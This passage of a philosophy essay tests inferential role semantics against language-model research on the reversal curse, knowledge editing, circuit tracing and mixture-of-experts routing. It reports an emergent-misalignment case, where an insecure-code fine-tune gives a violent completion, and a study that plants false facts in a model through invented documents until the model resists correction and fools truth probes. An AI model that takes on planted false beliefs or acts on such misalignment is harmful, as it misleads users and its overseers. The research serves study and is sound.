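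A distributional theory has the opposite problem. Suppose that the 6,000 programming examples contain two million tokens and the original training text had ten trillion. Fine-tuning would then have added one part in five million to the corpus, whereas Hemingway's story added about one part in 350 to Stein's novel. If the counts in the whole corpus fix a word's meaning, hardly any meaning has changed in the insecure-code model, yet its answers have changed a great deal. A distributional theorist can accept that meanings have hardly changed and call the change in answers a change of disposition. Or the theorist can say that recent text counts for more, but then the theory needs a rule for how much more, which the notion of a distribution doesn't supply.

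### Can two checkpoints disagree?

The original toy model answers "rodent" and its low-rank copy answers "bird". On the total-role theory, this is only an apparent disagreement, like Ruth and Omar's over dogs, because "squirrel" has a different meaning in each model.

If that conclusion were true, ordinary practice in the field would make no sense. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination, for their purposes, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition assumes that the question means the same thing before and after. Any safety test that gives the same prompts to an old and a new checkpoint makes the same assumption.

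One reply is that the person asking supplies the meaning. "Which country is Milan in?" is an English question about Milan whoever answers it, and "Italy" and "Greece" are incompatible answers in English. This justifies the tests. But it shows only that the checkpoints disagree in the way two printed atlases can, which would be true even if neither model meant anything by its answers.

To say that two checkpoints disagree in a stronger sense, we need a reason to match the words in one with the words in the other. Researchers normally match them by spelling, which would go wrong for the model that had exchanged "dog" and "cat". Goldstone and Rogosky's notion of correspondence gives a better test, which is to match the words in whatever way leaves the fewest differences. This test pairs the old "cat" with the new "dog", and the apparent disagreements about purring vanish. For the copy that calls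 squirrels birds, the best match would depend on how many other inferences had also changed. The insecure-code models seem to have kept their general knowledge, so matching by spelling almost certainly leaves the fewest differences, and the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning can give conflicting answers to the same question.

It is less clear whether the conflict is a disagreement in belief. One version of DeepSeek-V3.1 produces a completion about ending the friendship and the other produces one about reaching for a gun, and neither completion is true or false. Two people who agree on every fact about a betrayal can still want to do different things about it, and the checkpoints may differ in that way while meaning the same thing by every word.

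## Reversed statements and edited facts: how far a change of belief spreads in a model

Fine-tuning usually changes thousands of answers together, which makes it hard to see how any one change affects the rest. In the holist's thought experiment, Ruth learns just one new thing about dogs, and the holist tells us what else must change. Researchers have in effect run this experiment on language models by teaching a model one fact, or overwriting one it already had, and then asking it about other facts.

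These experiments can measure whether other answers change when one belief does, and whether the right ones change. They don't test the total change thesis, because on that thesis every meaning changes by definition, even if Ruth answers every other question as she did before. But the results bear on an assumption of inferential role semantics, that inference connects a speaker's sentences.

### Daphne Barrington's film

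Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman to travel to space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models often can't do this.

They invented celebrities, so that no model could already know about them, and described them in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 of the facts the name always came first, and in another 30 the description did. A further group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that people state such facts either way round. Each fact had 30 paraphrases. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and then asked about the facts in new wordings. The largest version gave these results:

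| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is low partly because the researchers counted only exact matches, which are harder to achieve for a description than for a name. Exact matching explains the reverse results less well. Given the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one from the same data. Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference in any of twelve runs across four sizes of GPT-3. More training documents and different training settings didn't help.

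A test using facts about real people gave a similar but weaker result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When asked to name a child of the parents it had correctly identified, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. GPT-4's training data isn't public, so the gap may reflect how rarely people write about celebrities starting from their parents.

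But when the prompt contained the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the models reversed it almost perfectly. GPT-3 scored 100% in seven of the eight combinations of model size and order, and 96.7% in the other.

Some sentences of the form "A is B" don't support "B is A". Squirrels are animals, for example, but most animals aren't squirrels. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point and defines a valid reversal by the appropriate inverse relation, so that "parent of" becomes "child of". But "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is an identity statement, and identity is symmetrical, so the sentence can be reversed. If any inference is part of a word's meaning, this one is part of the meaning of "is" as much as the two rules are part of the meaning of "and". A molecularist should therefore find the result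 as awkward as a holist does.

### Why the reverse is missing

Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B. The training may therefore change how the model represents A to include information about B.

A small lookup table shows why this matters. Suppose that a layer stores facts in a table W, which turns a key (a vector for the thing the text is about) into a value (a vector for what the model knows about it). To store the fact about Daphne, training adds the product v·kᵀ to W, where k is the key for Daphne and v is the value for the film. If k has length 1, looking up Daphne now returns an extra

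v (k · k) = v

If m is the key for the film, looking up the film returns an extra v (k · m), which is 0 if k and m are at right angles. Even if they overlap, the table returns some of v, which is information about the film, not Daphne's name. To answer the reverse question, the model needs a second entry with m as the key and Daphne as the value.

Later work mostly supports this view. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns left to right. A fine-tuning method that departs from the usual objective raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to separate the effect of word order from the understanding of inverse relations, and attributes the reversal failures to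 word order. Its models that saw facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. So a model can apparently grasp that "child of" is the inverse of "parent of" and still fail to apply this to the facts it has stored.

Even training methods that make models better at reversal may not create a single fact that the model can use in either direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied such methods in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. The methods worked only if they made the model predict the first-mentioned item as well, and the internal representations looked like two separate entries in a lookup table, one for each direction.

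Training on more text doesn't remove the reversal problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, by which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. Even the whole internet will therefore state many facts in only one order. When the researchers trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, the models handled reversed statements much better. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) suggests that a different kind of network might reduce the problem, but doesn't test this.

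It is hard to say whether the largest current models still fail. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) still describe the problem as current. Their recipe for the training data raised success from near zero to 50%, but in a model of one billion weights, far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. Berglund and colleagues note that very large training sets state most useful facts in both orders, which would hide the failure. Asking a new chatbot about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would prove little, because so many discussions of the reversal curse now mention her son. A proper test would train the model on newly invented facts stated in only one order.

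### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

A reversal experiment adds a fact to a model, while a knowledge edit replaces one. The best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), works on the same kind of lookup table. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with an example in which a model that places the Space Needle in Seattle comes to place it in Paris.

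1. The researchers find where the model looks the fact up. They scramble the embedding of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer produces "Seattle", then restore one internal state at a time to see which brings the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the decisive states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.
2. They record the key k for "Space Needle" at that point, averaged over about 50 short random contexts.
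3. They search for a value v that makes the model say "Paris" while leaving its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as close as possible to what they were.
4. They change the layer's weights so that k now leads to v:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C records how the layer's keys usually overlap, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Its job is to protect other facts. In this example with invented numbers, the value (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris, and the Space Needle's key overlaps with that of Pike Place Market, which really is in Seattle:

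| Landmark | Key | Before | Edit without C | Edit with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 0) |

Without C, the market would also move most of the way to Paris, but C keeps it in place. A real layer has to handle far more keys than it can keep separate, so the formula can reduce the disturbance but not eliminate it.

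How far an edit spreads within the layer depends on which keys overlap, not on what follows from the new fact. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly suggests that, in whole models, an edit's side effects come mainly from correlations between representations. The lookup also works in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues cite the failure of ROME's edits to carry over to the reverse statement as evidence that models store the two directions differently.

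Meng and colleagues say that the condition in step 3, on the prompt "The Space Needle is a", controls "essence drift" and so helps to preserve the model's understanding of what the subject is. This separates what a thing is from what merely happens to be true of it, a distinction close to the one between meaning and belief that Quine attacked. The distinction comes from their choice of prompt rather than from anything in the network, and a different prompt would have protected different facts.

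ROME works well for its intended purpose of editing individual facts. In a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Prince's new brother

Giving the new answer is a small part of believing it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to check the rest. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question follow:

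| Test | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| A further fact about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| A further fact about Prince | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Other answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
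| Other facts about Prince | His mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Models scored at least 86.8% in every setting when the question used another name for the subject, but they did badly on the other questions. With ROME on GPT-2, accuracy averaged 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each kind of two-step question.

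Accuracy was also about 38% on the facts that should have stayed the same. Since the model had known these facts before, the edit must have destroyed more than half of them. The errors of a stronger model, LLaMA, show a similar pattern. Of 200 wrong answers after a ROME edit, only about a fifth repeated the old answer. In the rest, the model either declined to answer or said something wrong or irrelevant. The edits did change other answers, but seldom to the ones that follow from the new fact.

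Cohen and colleagues got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asking the question, without changing the model's weights. This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. GPT-3, which they tested only this way, averaged between 78% and 90% across three sets of edits.

### From Pixar to Beijing

A similar benchmark, introduced by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tests longer chains. If a model learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister, it should also change its answer to the question of who is married to the prime minister. Many of the chains use invented changes, such as this one about the film *WALL-E*:

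| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who created *WALL-E*? | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Who employed that person? | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Where are the employer's headquarters? | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The test question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in. To get from James Watt to Beijing, the model has to use a fact it already had, that Watt worked at the University of Glasgow. This fact was unrelated to the film before the edit. The table gives the results for GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

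| | Recalls every single fact in the chain | Answers the chained question | Answers it after writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the edited facts | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in these chains but still failed most of the questions. If ROME had left this limited ability to chain facts intact, we would expect a score of about 34% (84.6% of 40.5%), but the actual score was 7.4%.

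One explanation for why an edit doesn't spread to related answers is that editing damaged the model's reasoning. Another, which is worse for inferential role semantics, is that the unedited model often wasn't reasoning. Many texts say who is married to the prime minister, so a model can learn the answer as a separate fact. Its answers would then agree because the people who wrote the text were consistent, not because the model inferred one answer from another. Changing one answer wouldn't change the others, just as correcting one line of an encyclopedia doesn't correct the rest.

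Zhong and colleagues did much better with a method that keeps the edits in a separate list. The model splits a question into steps and checks each answer against the list. These are old models, though, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still used GPT-J in January 2026. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the best current systems would respond.

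### What a rational reviser would do

We can say that an edited model has failed to draw a consequence only if we know what the consequences are. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is often unclear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't decide which. The RippleEdits benchmark has the same difficulty. If Carminowe is Prince's brother, the model's earlier belief about at least one of their mothers may be wrong, but the benchmark treats Prince's mother as unchanged.

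Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because their background beliefs differ. Hase and colleagues refer to the "web of beliefs" described by Quine and J. S. Ullian, in which beliefs near the centre are harder to give up than those at the edge. The consequences of giving up a central belief are very hard to work out. For example, if the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and lied about it.

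Hase and colleagues avoided these problems by inventing a world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated 204 million tokens of text about people and things, with rules linking some facts to others, and trained a small model on it from scratch. In this world, where someone studied affects what job they are likely to have. An ideal reasoner who learns something new about a person's education should therefore update the probability of each job o like this:

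P(job o) = Σ P(job o | school u) · P(school u)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people from a certain university are politicians, compared with 5% of those from the school a woman was previously thought to have attended. A reasoner who becomes 95% sure that she went to the university instead should put the probability that she is a politician at 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 67%.

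The edited model learned the new school in every case. When the new school should have changed the ideal reasoner's answer about a linked fact, such as the person's job, the model gave the right answer 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

The result is clean, but the model was weak. It had only 83 million weights, and even before the edits it gave incoherent probabilities to a sentence and its negation. The standard is also demanding, because the training text stated people's jobs directly as well as linking jobs to schools. Someone who knew that a woman produced films would not normally decide that she was a politician on learning that she had gone to a different university. The rules of the invented world make this the right conclusion, but the direct statements about her job were good evidence against it.

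Hase and colleagues also ask whether it makes sense to treat a language model as something that revises its beliefs. It may be more like a database, which need not be consistent, or a simulator of the many authors whose text it learned from, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. And training a model to predict text does not train it to revise beliefs when the world changes.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

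Researchers have since found a way to make false facts spread further. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set out to measure how deeply a model believes something. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods:

- a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written for each fact
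- a direct edit to the weights, using a successor to ROME
- fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the false fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages

They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and those trained on documents usually acted on the false fact, but models with edited weights did not. When another model argued against the fact over several turns, the prompted models often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept to it and sometimes argued back. Giving a document-trained model up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference.

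This is partial evidence that consequences followed from the new belief. The documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, and this description included some of the fact's implications, so a model that wrote sensible oven code may have read something close to the answer. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a fact much better than paraphrases of one description, which fits the idea that the model learns many connected statements rather than deriving them from one. The effect on distant estimates is harder to explain this way. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

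The same model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to find the errors in a passage stating it. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge were generally the easiest to dislodge. This pattern resembles Quine and Ullian's web, with gravity near the centre and cake temperatures towards the edge, and is some evidence that the model's knowledge is connected. A simpler explanation is that the true law of gravity appears far more often in the original training text.

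The researchers also applied probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified all but the most plausible falsehoods. The invented documents contain more words expressing surprise than normal text, so this probe may have been responding to their style.

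*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two methods. It trains a model on invented documents while the relevant fact is in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model learns to treat whatever appears there as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave in to pushback more easily than models with the fact trained into their weights.

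### Integration or stability

These experiments leave the inferentialist with a dilemma. If changes do spread, a model that learns that Sunak has become prime minister would also revise who lives at 10 Downing Street, who is married to the prime minister and who chooses the cabinet. Its sentences would have the links that the theory requires, but each update would change the roles of many words, and two copies of the model updated on different newspapers would soon give the same words different roles. The instability objection would then concern actual changes in what the model infers, as well as the changes in meaning that follow from the theory's definition of meaning.

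If changes don't spread, "prime minister" keeps nearly all of its role after the update, so two checkpoints can share its meaning or come very close. But a model that names Sunak as prime minister and Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife is not inferring one answer from the other. What looked like an inferential role may only be a list of answers, which an atomist would welcome.

Direct edits seem to create two problems for the holist, because they disturb unrelated facts and fail to update the consequences of the edited fact. But they are weak evidence about the model, because an edit like ROME is closer to surgery than to learning. If a surgeon altered someone's memory by cutting into the brain, we wouldn't expect the patient's other beliefs to adjust. The reversal experiments are better evidence because they change a model through training, the same kind of process by which it learned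 everything else.

### Roles in degrees

The holist could say that having an inferential role is a matter of degree. After an edit from RippleEdits, a model correctly answers nearly all the questions that refer to the edited subject by another name, and some of those that need two steps of inference. Larger models edited with ROME did better than smaller ones, so roles may become more integrated as models grow. On this view, the two sides of the dilemma are ends of a scale, and a model's meanings become less stable as its roles become more integrated.

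This fits the scores on two-step questions, but not the reversal results. When the description came first in training, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. The role of "is the director of" in the model is nearly complete in one direction and nearly absent in the other, rather than a weak version of a person's understanding. An account in terms of degrees would need a measure that captures this difference, because averaging the two directions would make the relation look half understood.

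### Supposing and learning

A better reply separates what a model infers from the prompt from what it infers from its weights. Hartry Field's version of the theory identifies a thought's role with conditional probabilities, P(A | B), where the thinker supposes B. Putting a sentence in the prompt is close to asking a model to suppose it, and the RippleEdits prompt explicitly uses the words "Imagine that". Let F be the sentence about Daphne Barrington with her name first, and R the sentence stating the same fact with the film first. GPT-3 could infer R when F was in the prompt, so for this model P(R | F) is close to 1.

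A Bayesian who becomes certain of F should then set

P_new(R) = P_old(R | F)

After training on F, GPT-3 gave R no more probability than a random alternative. The model had the link from F to R but didn't use it when it learned F. The dilemma confuses having a link with using it, because it treats a fact's failure to spread as a sign that the link is missing. On Field's definition, a model can have richly connected roles and still update one belief at a time.

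The reversal test isn't enough evidence for the link, because its prompt contained the name and a model could succeed by copying it. The two-step questions in RippleEdits are better evidence. With the edit in the prompt, GPT-3 answered between 83% and 100% of the questions about further facts about the new item, such as the professions of Prince's siblings, which required it to combine the supposed fact with something in its weights. It did much worse on logical consequences, at 31% to 69%, partly because it often declined to answer.

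One problem with this reply is that nobody has checked more than a tiny sample of a model's conditional probabilities, and these depend on which text is likely as well as on what follows from what. The reply also doesn't help a strict holist, who holds that training on F changes every meaning because it changes some conditional probabilities. And it leaves the model with odd beliefs, since we normally expect a belief to lead to the right conclusions and hold up under challenge. A model draws the right conclusions from a fact in its prompt, but Slocum and colleagues found that it often drops the fact when challenged. When a fact is edited into the weights, the model answers direct questions about it correctly but does little else with it. Of the methods tested, only training on thousands of documents came close to meeting both expectations.

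### People who miss the consequences

People don't draw all the consequences of what they believe either. Hase and colleagues point out that a person thinks about a puzzling observation for a while and then moves on, which is reasonable, because working out every consequence would leave no time for anything else. If failing to draw consequences showed that a thinker lacked inferential roles, people would lack them too.

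People also have trouble with reversal. Most of us recite the alphabet backwards slowly and with mistakes, and people who learn French words by translating them into English often struggle to translate from English into French. Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found backward recall harder. But they know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their models, where learning a fact in one direction didn't raise the probability of the reverse at all.

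The comparison defends inferentialism against the charge that any missed consequence is fatal, but it doesn't explain why the models miss the ones they do. A person usually misses a consequence because the question hasn't come up. If someone asks Ruth who is married to the prime minister a week after the change of government, she may start to say "Carrie Johnson", then correct herself. The edited models in MQuAKE faced the same question and mostly got it wrong, even when they could write out the steps.

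Ruth also has the rest of the week to adjust her other beliefs. She reads more news, talks to Omar and notices what no longer fits, and she remembers some of what she works out. A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a conclusion it reaches in one conversation does not carry over to the next. Developers could train a model on the conclusions it draws. Training on the invented documents about cakes is similar, except that the researchers' own software worked out many of the consequences beforehand.

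## Modules and circuits: can meaning depend on only part of a network?

Ruth could change most of her beliefs about dogs without anyone doubting that she still means *dog* by "dog", but if she denied that dogs are animals, we would start to doubt it. Molecularism accepts this difference as real and holds that a few inferences fix what a word means, while the rest are beliefs. The inferentialist would also not have to choose between integration and stability, because a small core of inferences could stay the same while everything around it changed.

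### Small groups of words

A word's meaning may depend on only a few others. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of "kill", whose meaning seems to depend on "cause" and "die" and not much else. Dummett applied this idea to a whole language. He argued that some small sets of words have to be understood together, such as "male" and "female", or "father of", "mother of" and "child of". Other dependencies run in only one direction. You can't understand "I am afraid that I forgot that it was fragile" without understanding "fragile", but you can understand "fragile" without having met that sentence. Dummett added that understanding a sentence never requires understanding sentences of greater logical complexity. On his account, each word therefore relies on a limited set of others rather than on the whole language.

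These groups are hard to keep small. Dummett put "red", "blue", "green" and "brown" in one group. If "red" needs "blue" because both are colours, it seems to need "colour" as well, and "colour" may need "sound", since part of knowing what colours are is knowing that they are not sounds. Scientific terms are also a problem for the rule about complexity, because the laws that give "mass" its meaning are more complex than "This stone has a mass of two kilograms".

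The philosopher Christopher Peacocke explains a concept by what a thinker must be able to do to have it. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, gives the general form of Peacocke's account: F is the one concept C such that, to possess it, a thinker must meet a certain condition, A(C). For *and*, the thinker must find the two rules for "and" "primitively compelling", meaning that she finds them compelling without having derived them from anything else and without needing to treat their correctness as depending on anything further. The concept then stands for whatever makes those inferences valid. For *red*, the condition concerns what she is disposed to believe when she sees something red.

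Some concepts can't be given a condition on their own. Newton's second law, F = ma, connects force with mass, and a student who can't reason about one can't reason about the other. In such cases Peacocke allows a single condition to cover a group of concepts, which he calls a local holism. Unlike meaning holism, a local holism involves only a limited number of concepts. Ludwig questions how many concepts have conditions that don't presuppose the concept they are meant to explain, and regards *and* as one of the most favourable cases.

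Speakers needn't even agree on the whole core. Block describes a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis that a word needs only most of its defining inferences. If inferences A, B and C matter to the meaning of "if", then "if" means whatever satisfies A and B, or A and C, or B and C. Block presents this as a reply for holists, but a molecularist can use it too. The drawback is that a looser definition is more likely to fit several meanings.

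### Why Fodor and Lepore think the middle collapses

Devitt (1995), in *A Critique of the Case for Semantic Holism*, remarks that Fodor is as committed as the keenest holist to the claim that if some of an expression's inferences constitute its meaning, all of them do. Fodor became an atomist because he thinks this claim leads to holism, which he calls "a crazy doctrine".

Anyone who holds that only a few inferences determine a word's meaning needs a feature that sets those inferences apart. Fodor and Lepore think Quine has ruled out features that concern how we know things, such as being immune to revision, and they can't think of a plausible feature of any other kind. *A Case for Semantic Localism* (Devitt 1995) quotes a passage in which they mention such candidates as the length of the inferences or "whether they are tokened on Tuesday".

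Peacocke's condition looks vulnerable to Quine's attack because it depends on how thinkers accept an inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge and Timothy Williamson have argued against particular candidates for defining inferences on the ground that people can coherently doubt them. If someone can understand a word while doubting one of these inferences, accepting it isn't necessary for understanding the word.

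Atomism has problems of its own. A causal link might explain "cat", but it is hard to see what causal link would explain "unless" or "quickly". Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, reports another problem from the philosopher Emma Borg. We can say "I hit the bat against the wall" but not "I cut the knife against a rope". Borg's explanation is that the meaning of "hit", unlike that of "cut", includes something about the movement before the contact. A theory that only pairs "hit" with hitting and "cut" with cutting doesn't predict the difference between the two sentences.

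### Devitt's principle

Michael Devitt has made the most sustained attempt to supply the missing principle. His *Precis of Coming to Our Senses* (1997) separates two questions. The first is why a particular property consists of these inferences and not others. Devitt dismisses it, because any property consists of some things and not others, and there may be nothing more to say. The second is what makes a particular set of inferences a *meaning*, which he agrees needs an answer. He answers that we ascribe meanings for two purposes, to explain what people do and to use what they say and think as a guide to the world. A set of inferences is a meaning if it serves those purposes. Devitt argues that the inferences that serve them are the ones that help to fix what a word refers to.

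Devitt also denies that this brings back the distinction Quine attacked. If the link to "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor", then "All bachelors are unmarried" reduces to "All unmarrieds are unmarried", a truth of logic. This explains what makes the sentence true, but not how anyone knows it, and he allows that experience could in principle lead us to revise even logic.

Devitt's case for small meanings starts from how we ordinarily ascribe beliefs. We say that engineers and people who know nothing about machines all believe that the wheel is an important invention. Their inferences about wheels differ enormously, so what we ascribe to all of them can't include most of those inferences. He adds that we generally prefer properties that many things can share. An economist who defined "capitalist" by every relation in an economy would need a new property for every moment and could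 explain very little with any of them.

Yen accepts that Devitt has a principle but doubts that his arguments favour it over holism. One objection, from the philosopher Joseph Levine, is that a successful explanation may leave out things that mattered. Striking a match explains why it lit, even though the match also needed oxygen. Yen's own objection is that a holist can explain shared meanings too, since different sets of inferences can fix the same meaning. This is Jackman's reply to the instability objection, and it works equally well here. On Devitt's principle, inferences count only because they help to fix reference, so this kind of molecularism is a modest form of inferential role semantics.

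Yen also shows why examples don't establish the boundary. Suppose that "bachelor" keeps its meaning when a speaker stops inferring "frustrated" from it. The inference may still have been relevant, just as one answer in an exam can count towards the result without changing it. To show that it was irrelevant, we would at least have to change that one inference and keep all the others the same. Nobody can do this to a person, but an engineer can come closer with a network by changing one component and leaving the rest of the weights alone.

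### From Dallas to Austin

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that whether analytic truths exist is an empirical question. Grindrod suggests that a defender of basic meanings could look for evidence in the features of language models. If a trained network kept a few of a word's inferences apart from the rest, that separation might provide a boundary that philosophers have failed to find by reflection.

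Researchers can look for such a boundary by tracing how a model reaches an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a Claude model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced which others.

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes what enters a step of the model and predicts what comes out.
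2. They run the prompt and keep the attention shares fixed. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then its strength multiplied by the weight that connects them.
3. They discard the weak links and group similar features.
4. They check the diagram by changing features in the original model and seeing whether its answer changes as expected.

Grindrod reports that the Dallas prompt activated features for capitals and states, then a feature for Texas, which helped make "Austin" more likely. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed, so the model was partly inferring the answer and partly recalling an association. The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying account of only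 about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a clear example like this one isn't typical.

This is encouraging for inferential role semantics after the edited models, whose answers often looked like items on a list. But it gives little support to molecularism, which needs the same few inferences to matter every time a word is used. Nobody thinks that the meaning of "Dallas" includes the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, and a person who believes that Houston is the capital can still mean Dallas by "Dallas". The circuit shows which information the model used to answer one question, and a question about Dallas's football team would presumably use a different circuit. The result is closer to Akeel Bilgrami's view that only the beliefs relevant to a particular conversation fix what a speaker means in it.

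The boundary of a circuit also depends on which links the researcher discards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "Austin" is 8. The Texas feature contributes 3, the capitals feature contributes 2, the direct route from "Dallas" contributes 0.6, and 40 minor features contribute 0.06 each.

| Smallest contribution kept | Features in the circuit | Share of the score explained |
|---|---|---|
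| 1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 43 | 100% |

Each row accurately describes the same calculation. A circuit can be kept small only by leaving out a good deal of what happened. This wouldn't matter if the important contributions were always much larger than the rest, but a single diagram can't show that they are. The features also vary with the method, as Leask and colleagues found when they changed the size of their autoencoders.

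### Experts without subjects

Some networks have divisions that their designers built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and runs only some of them for each token. A small component called a router takes the token's vector x, calculates a score for each expert, and picks the highest. With two experts per token, the output is

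y = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x)

where E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts and p₁ and p₂ are their shares, which sum to 1. The main purpose is to save computation, since a model can have many more weights than it uses for any one token.

The name "mixture of experts" suggests that one expert might specialize in biology and another in law. Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in late 2023, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and every layer uses two of its experts for each token. If a layer divided tokens equally among its experts regardless of subject, each expert would handle about 25% of the tokens in any kind of text. An expert that specialized in biology would handle a much larger share of the tokens in biology papers than in philosophy papers.

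Mixtral's developers looked for experts that specialise by subject and found little sign of them. The distribution of tokens among experts was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and only slightly different for a set of mathematics problems. The patterns they noticed were more about form, such as the indentation in computer code. Mixtral is one early model, and later ones have many more and smaller experts, which may specialise more. But its results show that separate blocks of weights don't automatically specialise in separate subjects.

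The routing also allows many combinations of experts. There are 28 ways to choose two experts from eight in each layer, so a token could take any of about 10⁴⁶ routes through the 32 layers. All tokens share the same embedding table and attention steps, whichever experts they use.

A developer could force experts to specialise by training each one on a different subject. The boundaries between experts would then come from how the developer sorted the data, and they would be the wrong kind for molecularism. A biology expert would learn that squirrels are rodents, but also how many nuts they bury, how long they live and which parasites they carry. The molecularist wants to keep most of this knowledge out of the meaning of "squirrel". The word also appears in children's stories and recipes, which would belong to other experts.

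### Removing parts of a network

Tracing and routing show which parts of a network are active. To find out which parts it needs, researchers disable some of them and test what the model can still do. They usually set the chosen units to zero or to their average activity, run several tasks, and then repeat the tests with an equal number of randomly chosen units. They need this comparison to tell whether the damage came from losing those particular units or just from losing that many.

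In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues published an experiment of this kind on 18 language models. They used a method from neuroscience to find the units that respond to language, comparing each unit's activity on sentences with its activity on lists of made-up words. Removing the units that responded most selectively to sentences severely damaged the models' performance on language tests, while removing random units did not. They also looked for units specialised in reasoning or in understanding what other people think, and found them in some models but not in others.

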